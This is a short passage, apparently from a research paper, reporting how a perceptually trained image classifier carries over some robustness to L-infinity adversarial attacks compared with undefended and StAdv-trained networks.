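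Robustness to one threat can partly carry over to another. The perceptually trained network was not trained on L-infinity attacks but withstands 28.6% of them at 8/255, compared with none for an undefended network and 0.1% for the network trained on StAdv. Training can thus produce some L-infinity robustness if it covers a broad set of other changes, but training against a narrow set produces almost no robustness outside that set.
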